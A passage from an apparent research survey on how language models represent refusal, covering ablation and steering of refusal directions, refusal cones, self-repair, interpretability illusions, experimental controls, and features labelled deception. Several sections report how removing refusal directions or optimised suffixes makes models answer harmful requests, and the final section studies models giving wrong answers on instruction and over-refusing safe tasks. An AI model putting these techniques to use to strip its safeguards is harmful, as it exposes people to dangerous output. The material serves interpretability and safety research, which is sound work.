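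| Model | Dataset | Explicit refusals | Other ways of not engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Reddit | 19.7% → 0.5% | 15.6% → 18.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | SH-Detection | 31.3% → 0.0% | 6.1% → 14.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | X-Sensitive | 30.4% → 0.7% | 9.5% → 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit | 18.6% → 0.0% | 15.4% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SH-Detection | 21.1% → 0.0% | 8.5% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | X-Sensitive | 27.2% → 0.0% | 11.9% → 0.0% |

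(The percentages are high because Goel and colleagues deliberately selected posts that each model had refused, along with a similar number that it hadn't.)

Phi-4-mini stopped refusing explicitly, but its other forms of non-engagement stayed about as common as before or became more common. Without its wording state, the invented model likewise stopped apologising but still declined. In Llama-3.1-8B, every form of non-engagement almost disappeared, so its refusal direction must affect more than the wording of explicit refusals. It could carry the decision or something before it.

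Removing the direction also made both models less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm. Llama named it in 73.7% of its replies to the Reddit posts before the removal and in 52.6% after. The direction may help the models recognise the risk, which would make it a prerequisite. But refusals in this setting often mention the risk as part of a standard message, so the mentions may have disappeared only because that message did. The replies alone can't show whether a model recognised a risk it didn't mention.

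Engaging more often didn't make Llama's replies safer. On the Reddit posts, the share with at least one fault on a 29-item checklist, such as inattention or inaccurate information, rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. A response protocol written by clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. It also lowered activation along the refusal direction, so Goel and colleagues added the lost amount back while keeping the protocol in the prompt. In Phi-4-mini, refusals partly returned, but only 3.7% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. Reply quality evidently depends on other states besides the one this direction carries.

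### The stage in each model

In most of the models that researchers have examined, some recognition of harm seems to precede the refusal direction. Results are much less consistent on whether the direction carries the decision to refuse or the wording of the refusal.

| Model | Most informative result | Stage it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, Llama 2, Llama 3 | Adding the direction gives "No" even for the bomb request | Wording, though a decision squeezed into a fixed answer is possible |
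| Gemma 2 2B | Entries for particular harms raise the direction | After the judgement; decision or wording |
| OLMo-3-7B | Recognised harm raises the direction, and replies without it still redirect the user | After the judgement; probably wording |
| Phi-4-mini | Explicit refusals stop but other non-engagement continues | Wording |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moral judgement gets worse, and all forms of non-engagement stop | A mixture that includes part of the judgement |
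| Qwen2.5-7B | The interchange test is inconclusive | Unresolved |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No candidate removes refusals coherently | No single direction to place |

The entry for Llama-3.1-8B combines two studies that may not have used the same "refusal direction". In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, removing the direction roughly halved refusals of harmful requests. Goel and colleagues removed theirs at every layer, which cut these refusals from 87% to 2%.

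None of the results separates the decision from the judgement of harm and the wording. An experiment could do this by removing the direction from a single model and then asking it whether the request is harmful, using answers such as "A" and "B" that are unrelated to refusing. It would also count evasions and deliberately weak answers as refusals. If the model still recognised the harm but no longer refused in any form, the direction would be a good candidate for carrying the decision.

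## Whether refusal has one carrier or many

If researchers remove a state and the model still refuses, the state may be a by-product of refusal, or another part of the model may have compensated for its loss. Such compensation probably occurred when Arditi and Obeso ablated attention heads in Llama-2 7B. Similarly, if several different directions all produce refusals, the model may have several refusal mechanisms, or the directions may all act through the same one.

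### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds involve harm, such as help with crimes. Others involve requests that are incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with a body. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it should decline and on 32 harmless ones.

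In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95.

Yet steering with any of the directions had much the same effect. The models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. That somewhat overstates the directions' similarity, because their effects can hardly differ once a model refuses everything. At a medium strength in Gemma, the direction for requests that humanize the model and the one from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, both gave a 95% refusal rate on harmful prompts, but the rates on harmless prompts were 38% and 65% respectively.

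The directions mainly changed *how* the models refused. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, the humanizing direction made the model answer that it was "not capable of stealing money". The direction for incomplete requests made it say that it couldn't understand the question. In Gemma, all 25 replies tested with the humanizing direction cited the model's own limits. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where replies under the same direction most often cited safety.

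### Separate reasons and a shared later stage

These results are what one would expect if separate states, each representing a reason to decline, feed into one later stage that produces the refusal:

$$\text{harm, missing information, missing ability} \rightarrow \text{shared stage} \rightarrow \text{refusal}$$

Adding any of the reasons would activate the shared stage and make the model refuse. The added reason would also affect the model's explanation. Removing one reason would stop only the refusals that depend on it.

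The last prediction held up fairly well. Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on prompts it had previously refused. Gemma then refused none of the requests for hate speech or help with crimes, but it still refused 45% of the humanizing requests and 34% of the incomplete ones.

Removing the shared stage itself should stop every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70–87% of refusals across the three models. But their appendix gives averages of 35–46% for directions built from even samples of the 11 kinds. The 70–87% figures instead match the best results from other recipes. In Qwen, the best recipe used prompts from a single safety dataset, so its result is poor evidence for a core shared by all 11 kinds.

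At least two other explanations fit the steering results. One is that the directions overlap. The XSTest direction and the one for incomplete requests are nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.06), but each has a cosine of 0.55 with the direction for requests that raise safety concerns, so steering with either also pushes the model along that third direction. If that push causes the refusals, the steering vectors already contain the shared part, and the model doesn't need to combine the different reasons for refusal later.

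The other explanation is that each direction encodes a particular wording, such as "I'm just a text-based AI" or "I don't know what that means". Joad and colleagues collected their activations just before the reply, when the model may already have prepared its wording. The eleven directions could then all be downstream effects and still produce text that a classifier counts as refusal.

Evidence from sparse autoencoders doesn't settle whether refusal has one carrier or many. Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with each of 11 kinds of refusal, and nearly 900 features appeared on every list. But few features are active at any one token, so much of each list may consist of features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

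A refusal direction can also contain many features, but only one with much effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes an autoencoder entry for apologies that was active in 97% of a model's refusals to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Adding that entry's direction never made the model open with an apology. A different entry produced the opening word of the refusal and had the causal effect.

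### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by comparing prompts. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They also required that ablating it not change the replies to harmless requests.

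They then looked for whole regions in which every direction worked. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, a cone contains all the mixtures

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

apart from zero. With two directions, this is the wedge between two arrows. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

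A refusal cone is weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it might seem, because a single mechanism can produce one. Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers, and a single later stage adds them and refuses if the sum is above 4. A harmful request gives (3, 3), with a sum of 6. Ablating either number reduces the sum to 3, so the model complies. A harmless request gives (1, 1), and adding 3 to either number raises the sum to 5, so the model refuses. Every mixture of the two directions also works, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though it decides at only one stage.

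Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that perpendicular directions need not be independent, since ablating one often lowered the reading along another in later layers. They therefore searched for directions whose readings stayed nearly the same when they ablated the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of harmful requests the model answered rose as they ablated more of these directions together. With four or more, the model answered more of these requests than it did after they ablated the usual difference-of-means direction. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers produced no such increase.

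This is good evidence that refusal has several contributors that researchers can remove separately. They may still feed into one later stage, since the toy model's two numbers would pass the same test. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction on the same target replies, generated using the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. If the difference-of-means direction mainly affects the wording of refusals, the new directions could be several ways of changing that wording.

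Gradient descent might also find directions that a model never normally uses. To check this, the researchers searched for suffixes that reduced the reading along one of the independent directions. The suffixes they found made the model comply with 36% of harmful requests, about as many as ablating the direction did. Text can therefore change this reading, though the researchers had optimised these suffixes to do so.

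### Refusing harmless tasks

A model over-refuses when it declines a safe request that resembles a harmful one, for example by refusing to translate the question "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that ablating the usual refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but had a smaller effect on over-refusal.

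The directions for over-refusal differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. At layer 17, their average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues conclude that no single direction can remove over-refusal cleanly, and that each task needs its own intervention. Their task-specific steering eliminated over-refusal and disrupted the refusal of harmful requests less.

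This is a good practical reason to use several directions, but a low cosine doesn't rule out a shared carrier, because each direction also picks up the content of its prompts. Suppose both directions contain the same refusal component, with length 1, plus an unrelated component of length 1.2 that reflects this content. Their cosine is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.2^2} \approx 0.41$$

even though the refusal component is identical. The weaker effect of ablation on over-refusal is better evidence for an additional carrier. Even so, the shared component makes up only part of the direction that the researchers ablated.

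### Testing the best layer

In 2026, a researcher who replicated the original experiment on Llama-3.1-8B tested whether refusal depends on the layer that gives the best refusal direction, or whether that layer is just a convenient place to find it. The best direction came from layer 12, and ablating it at every layer made the model answer 97 of 100 harmful requests. Ablating each layer's own direction instead had the same result, and when the researcher left layer 12 out of this second ablation, the model answered 98.

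So it isn't necessary to intervene at layer 12. This is weaker evidence that refusal is redundant across layers, because whatever layer 12 adds stays in the residual stream. If layer 13's direction is similar, ablating it at layer 13 also removes what layer 12 added. To test whether refusal depends on layer 12's contribution, the researcher would have to block only what that layer adds.

The three ablations did differ on a finer measure, a score based on how strongly the model favoured opening with a refusal. The score averaged −3.67 when the researcher ablated layer 12's direction at every layer, but about −1 in the other two conditions. Layer 12 therefore seems to be the best place to find a direction that works throughout the model, even though intervening at layer 12 is unnecessary.

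### Self-repair

A model can also compensate for an ablation while it is running, which researchers call self-repair. An early example came from the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Three attention heads help write the right name, but ablating them changes the model's preference for that name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. *Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes the small change to eight backup heads that take over. When researchers removed the original three heads and held the heads its method identified at their normal outputs, the preference fell sharply.

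McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such backups. They also found late MLP layers that reduce the score of whichever token the model currently favours.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the compensation to normalisation. A model rescales its activations before using them, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Another part came from a few neurons in late layers. The study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

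Refusal may have backup features. According to Joad and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) identified "hydra" refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. Such features would explain why ablating one refusal feature can leave the behaviour unchanged. A search of the intact model could easily miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until researchers remove the component it replaces.

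### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are often counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the intact model. When researchers remove the signal, the opposition goes away too, so compensation doesn't always mean that a second carrier has switched on.

They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the effect on the answer. They changed the core's activation in steps and measured the contribution of components in later layers. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the core's signal, 1 in the normal run and −1 when it takes the value for the opposite answer, a later component's contribution was roughly

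$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A counterweight has a negative $\gamma$.

For example, suppose the core contributes 5 to the right answer and a counterweight has own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −3. Normally, the counterweight contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the total is 3. Removing the core's signal sets $\lambda$ to 0, so the core contributes nothing, the counterweight contributes 1, and the total is 1. The ablation lowers the total by only 2, even though the core was contributing 5 and no backup has taken over.

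Of 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 depended reliably on its signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well, whereas a component that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues studied only components linked to words for truth and falsity, and only single-token answers, so the proportions may be quite different for refusal.

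Counterweights probably aren't the whole explanation either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less until they had almost stopped, as one would expect of counterweights. The net response of the backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backups didn't reproduce this response, so the backups must have been reacting to changes elsewhere in the model.

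The same work on counterweights shows that "removing" a signal can mean different things. If $v$ is the value researchers set, $m$ is the midpoint between the activations on two contrasting prompts and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first, the strength of the signal after the intervention is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

In the toy model used earlier to explain ablation, a harmful prompt had a reading of 7 along the refusal direction and the harmless prompts averaged 1.4. The midpoint is 4.2, and the difference, harmless minus harmful, is −5.6. Setting the reading to zero gives $\lambda$ = −1.5, beyond the harmless prompts at −1. An ablation can therefore reverse a signal that researchers only meant to remove, and its strength varies from one pair of prompts to the next.

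### The case for steering instead

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to study how Gemma 3 4B represents the characters it plays. They avoid relying on ablation, arguing that it understates a feature's role because other features may carry part of the same information and the model can work it out again at another token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they believed it was tied to. Steering adds a signal, so they think other carriers can't hide its effect.

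The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that the first half of the argument is right. Refusal may be another example. Adding one of Joad and colleagues' safety directions at full strength made Gemma refuse every test prompt, but ablating that direction stopped only 1.8% of refusals.

But the preliminary check could also mean that the features had less to do with the behaviour than the researchers thought. If they linked a feature to a behaviour because of steering, they can't use that link to show that ablation gave the wrong answer.

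Steering may also *overstate* a feature's role by activating a dormant pathway. Danilov and colleagues used strong steering, at twice a feature's highest recorded activation. At least 40% of random directions, and up to 72% depending on the layer, also passed their test for a consistent effect. Most of these effects were hard to classify, and none made the model behave more like its default assistant character, so the more specific results are more trustworthy than the pass rate suggests.

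Steering can also miss a real cause if a refusal needs two signals at once and researchers add only one. It is a useful complement to ablation, but it can't show whether the model was using the feature before researchers added it.

### Interpreting an ablation that changes nothing

An ablation that leaves refusal unchanged supports calling the ablated state a downstream effect only if researchers have shown that the ablation worked and ruled out backups that could produce refusal without that state. Studies that apply magnetic pulses to the brain also need evidence that the intervention had an effect.

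| Why refusal might continue | How to check |
|---|---|
| The ablation missed the state, or later layers restored it | Read the state again at later layers and tokens, and look for some other effect of the ablation |
| A backup took over | Ablate the possible backups too, or hold them at their values from the intact run |
| A counterweight relaxed | Vary the strength of the signal and see whether the opposition falls in proportion |
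| The measure was too coarse | Measure how likely a refusal is, instead of only counting refusals |

Later layers can restore a state even after a successful ablation, as also happens with some features labelled deception. Holding a possible backup at its normal value works only if that value doesn't already carry the removed signal, because otherwise holding it there puts the signal back.

A finer measure can reveal an effect before the behaviour changes, such as the loss of one of several redundant carriers.

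The safety direction that stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals doesn't meet this standard. Another direction, computed from prompts in the same dataset, stopped 76%. The first direction may have missed most of the state that mattered for refusal, or other carriers may have replaced it, so the low percentage is no reason to call it a downstream effect.

The humanizing requests that Gemma still declined after a safety direction was ablated are more informative, because the ablation clearly worked. Gemma stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crimes. The remaining refusals therefore don't depend on that direction alone, although a backup mechanism could have produced them once the direction was removed.

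The state might still be a cue correlate after all these checks. To rule that out, researchers would first have to find the decision to refuse, then remove it.

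## Whether an effect comes from the feature or from the disturbance

Ablation, patching and steering can all put a model into a state it would never otherwise reach. If its behaviour then changes, the cause may be the feature researchers meant to alter or a side effect of the intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions often push activations outside the model's normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate routes through the network that ordinary prompts never use, and can still produce exactly the behaviour researchers predicted.

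### A patch that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how patching along a single direction can produce an effect that comes from the disturbance rather than the feature. A direction is *causally disconnected* if changing the activation along it never affects the output. A direction is *dormant* if swapping its value between ordinary inputs has almost no effect, but more unusual values would change the output. Patching along a direction that combines the two can make it look like the mechanism behind a behaviour.

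*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Prompt A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and prompt B produces (0, 0, 0). The rest of the model outputs the sum of the second and third numbers, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The third number normally produces this difference. The first number also differs between the prompts but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is 0 for both prompts.

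Now suppose researchers patch from A into B along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The reading along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$ for A and 0 for B, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ to B's activation.

| Patch from A into B | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along $v$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

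The patch along $v$ gives A's output even though the third number is still 0. It takes information from a number the model ignores and writes it into one that the model can use but normally doesn't.

Ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Removing $v$ from A's activation leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0 because the second number now cancels the third. So $v$ passes both the removal test and the addition test. The argument for combining the two tests relied on the assumption that removing a direction wouldn't stop ordinary refusals if the model doesn't normally use that direction, but this example shows that it can. Researchers who relied on $v$ would mistake the first number, which is only a cue correlate, for part of the mechanism.

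Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model chooses which of two people a sentence should name next. They trained a direction in one MLP so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. This patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Removing the disconnected part of the direction shrank the reduction to 13.5%, and patching the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the preference. They could find effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one didn't require anything the MLP had learned.

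A direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in the residual stream did much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% without the disconnected part. They therefore recommend working in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch. This is somewhat reassuring about refusal directions, which researchers usually take from the residual stream.

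### The reply and the evidence since

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects are facts about distributed representations and that calling them illusions is a mistake. Activations vary in many ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. The reply addresses an earlier version of the paper, and Geiger is also an author of the published version.

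Their example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Both sides agree that the third number carries the signal. Patching along that number's direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives 5. After Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of this direction, the patch gives only 1.8, so the direction fails the test even though both sides accept it.

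The figure of 1.8 assumes that the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. Rescaling that part to length 1 gives the full 5, but the same is true for $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the kind of direction that worried Makelov and colleagues. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, so it keeps *more* of its effect than the genuine one. The test therefore fails to identify the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

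Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only return the other fact's answer.

These are good objections to the test and to some of the evidence, but the patch along $v$ still gives a wrong account of how the model normally produces its output on prompt A. The patch does show that the second number *could* carry the signal.

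The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Liu and Chen (2026), *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure that none was active on any benchmark prompt. They could then switch a pathway off to see which interventions had relied on it. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they trained directions to swap the answer. When the pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

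Liu and Chen intervened in the residual stream, so intervening there isn't a complete safeguard. Checking that the altered activation looks natural doesn't help much either. On the pronoun task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the other successful swaps did.

Liu and Chen held later neurons within their normal range in unmodified models and measured how much of each intervention's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons leaving that range, which suggests that successful interventions in those models seldom depend on unused pathways. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only when they barred the search from the directions that normally carry the answer. However, the check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and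 only the combination is unusual. On such pathways it scored 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models, where 0.5 is chance.

The risk that an effect comes from the disturbance rather than the feature is probably greatest for directions found by gradient descent, such as Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal cones, because the search optimizes for the effect regardless of how a direction produces it. A difference of means involves no such search.

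### Finding structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem.

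Méloux and colleagues randomised all the weights of the language model BERT and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions along which its activations varied were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still carried some information about the input words, which predict sentiment. Méloux and colleagues also cite other work that obtained plausible autoencoder features, circuits and causal abstractions from random networks.

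Their remedy is to apply the same method to the trained model and to $B$ randomised copies, and then compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, as in their experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so one random copy that matched the trained model would be enough to reject the finding.

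Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

A probe that separates bomb requests from soup requests might also work on a network with random weights, just by picking up on the weapon words. Testing the probe on randomized copies of the model guards against mistaking information that any network would pass along for a judgement the model has learned to make. Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. A trained model could have an internal state that tracks vocabulary and passes the test, yet never use that state.

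They think the deeper problem is that several explanations often fit the same evidence. They want researchers to specify the causal questions an explanation should answer, the explanations being compared and the measure of error, and then to report how uncertain the result is.

### Ablation specificity

A feature can also match the right direction and still fail a causal test. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy network that squeezes 32 known features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. A sparse autoencoder recovered all 22 by a common standard, which requires an entry whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the true one, ignoring sign. Bal then ablated each entry and calculated

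$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the matching feature}}{\text{average change in the other features}}$$

A value near 1 means the ablation affected its target about as much as everything else. The median was 168.8, so most entries were very precise. Two of the 22 entries scored exactly zero, although their cosines were above 0.9999. They were never active when their features were present, so ablating them removed nothing.

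The network had stored some features in pairs, as opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder used one entry for both features in a pair, and because entries can't go below zero, each entry was active for one feature and inactive for the other. Steering along the entry's direction with a negative sign still produced the inactive feature, with a specificity of 310 in one case. Researchers who only ablated the entry would have wrongly concluded that its direction had no causal role.

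In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched entries were never active. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as up to 77% of the features that passed the matching standard. But this autoencoder recovered only 11% of the features by that standard, so most of the 17 did not pass it. In a later run with different weights, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inactive.

Real models may give much weaker results. Bal tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small and lowered the required cosine to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, with a median specificity of 1.63 and a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34. Ablating these entries therefore wasn't clearly more specific than causing general damage, though seven concepts are too few for a firm conclusion.

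Bal also found a mistake in the first version of the steering test, which assumed that every entry points the same way as its feature. When one pointed the opposite way, the test pushed the feature below zero and the output stage cut off negative values, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the correct sign, the effect was positive. The same mistake would be easy to make with Heidari and colleagues' "evaluation awareness" direction, on which a high score means the model's state looks *less* like that of a model being tested.

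### Controls for steering and ablation

Five controls deal with most of these problems:

| Control | Mistake about roles that it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Calling a cue correlate a prerequisite or substrate when any disturbance of that size would change the behaviour |
| Several strengths, with both signs | Calling a cue correlate a cause because extreme steering opened an unused route, or dismissing a real cause because the sign was wrong |
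| Fluency and unrelated behaviour | Calling a component that every reply needs a prerequisite or substrate of refusal |
| Held-out prompts | Calling a state the substrate when it only tracks a cue in the original prompts |
| Positive control | Calling a prerequisite or substrate a downstream effect or cue correlate because the intervention didn't work |

A direction that encodes only the wording of refusals could pass all five tests, so researchers still need separate experiments to distinguish the judgement, the decision and the wording.

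Random directions are often too weak a control. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, found that planes made from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared its steering vectors with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.824, and none of the others exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175. That comparison alone would suggest the effect was specific to the intended vector, but three comparison vectors that weren't random scored between 0.612 and 0.665.

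Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used two further controls. One was a direction computed from the same examples with shuffled labels. The other was matched to the real direction by how much it disturbed the model's other predictions, which is useful because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Raj's directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, clearly outperformed both controls. By contrast, the harm direction that seemed to flip Llama-3.1-8B's answers lost its effect once Reblitz-Richardson matched the steering strength and added a random direction as a control.

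Raj tested nine strengths from −2 to 2, a range that would have exposed Bal's sign error. A gradual response at moderate strengths is better evidence than a sudden change at an extreme one, but the effect could still come through a route the model doesn't normally use. In the three-number example, the output rises in exact proportion to the amount added along $v$. Researchers would have to patch the first and second numbers separately to discover that neither works alone.

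Strong steering can make a model incoherent, as in the persona experiment and some studies of test awareness. It can also harm unrelated abilities. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. On new questions, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still met a limit of one percentage point and changed the behaviour as intended, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three tests.

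Autoencoders add another source of damage, because replacing an activation with its imperfect reconstruction changes the model before anyone edits a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, which adds only the intended change to the original activation:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the autoencoder's entries before and after the edit, and $D$ turns entries back into directions. An edit that changes no entries should leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was, which is easy to check.

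The effects Raj measured on held-out examples correlated closely (0.945) with those on the examples used to choose the settings. But the held-out examples came from the same multiple-choice datasets, and the effects carried over unevenly when the models wrote freely. New kinds of prompt are a better test of whether a direction depends on some cue in the original set.

Researchers can run a positive control, which applies the same procedure to a case where they already know it should work. Such a control exposed Bal's sign error, using a small model built so that the right answer was known. In studies of refusal, the control could be a direction known to stop refusals in the same model. In Joad and colleagues' results, ablating one safety direction hardly affected Gemma's refusals, but ablating another direction from the same dataset stopped most of them, so ablation could clearly work in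 that model.

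## What features labelled deception stand for

A transcript usually shows whether a model refused, but often doesn't show whether it was deceptive, because the same sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. "The tests passed" is deceptive only if the model had information that they had failed and wrote the sentence to make the user believe otherwise. The honest and deceptive situations that researchers compare also nearly always differ in ways other than honesty.

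### What changes along with deception

Researchers who want to find a model's intent to mislead are looking for a state that makes the model favour a reply because the reply will leave someone with a false belief. Telling a model to lie about the capital of France changes much more than that state. The model also represents the instruction, perhaps takes on the character of a liar, and prepares a false answer. A direction computed from such prompts could represent any of these.

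| What a state might represent | Possible role | Where it occurs without intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the truth | Prerequisite | The model answers correctly |
| An instruction to lie | Prerequisite if the model acts on it, cue correlate if the state only registers the words | A teacher asks for a wrong option for a quiz |
| Role-play | Prerequisite if the character has a reason to deceive, otherwise cue correlate | A villain lies in a story the user requested |
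| Secrecy | Prerequisite if it gives a reason to deceive, otherwise cue correlate | The model openly declines to reveal a password |
| Intent to mislead | Substrate | None |
| Falsehood of the reply | Downstream effect | The model makes an honest mistake |

Huan and colleagues derived their "direction of lying" from instructions that vary most of these factors at once. Other studies define deception differently, so features with the same label may have little in common.

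### Wrong answers on request

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had chat models judge factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They told the model to be honest in one prompt, asked only for "True" or "False" in a neutral one, and in a third called the model a dishonest assistant and told it to assess the statement incorrectly. Deception in this study therefore means giving a wrong answer on request, which needn't mislead the person who requested it.

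On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.1% correctly under the honest prompt and 10.3% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B largely did not follow the deceptive instruction, and its accuracy stayed at 92.2%. Sparse autoencoder features looked similar under the honest and neutral prompts but shifted sharply under the deceptive prompt, especially around layers 10–15 in Llama. Long and colleagues found several features that consistently "flip" and describe them as a compact "honesty subspace".

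The comparison doesn't fully support that name. Only the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", so features that respond to those words would flip too. Comparing the statements Llama got wrong under the deceptive prompt with those it still got right would be more informative, because the instruction would be the same in both groups.

Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's coming answer, and these worked well under all three prompts. They suggest that the model keeps the fact intact and switches the answer in later layers, though they note that probes can't prove this. The result is also ambiguous because they trained a separate probe for each prompt. A model that reverses every answer outputs "True" for exactly the false statements, so a probe trained on those answers could be detecting either the planned answer or the fact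 with the sign reversed.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this kind of ambiguity perfect aliasing and shows how misleading it can be. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either.

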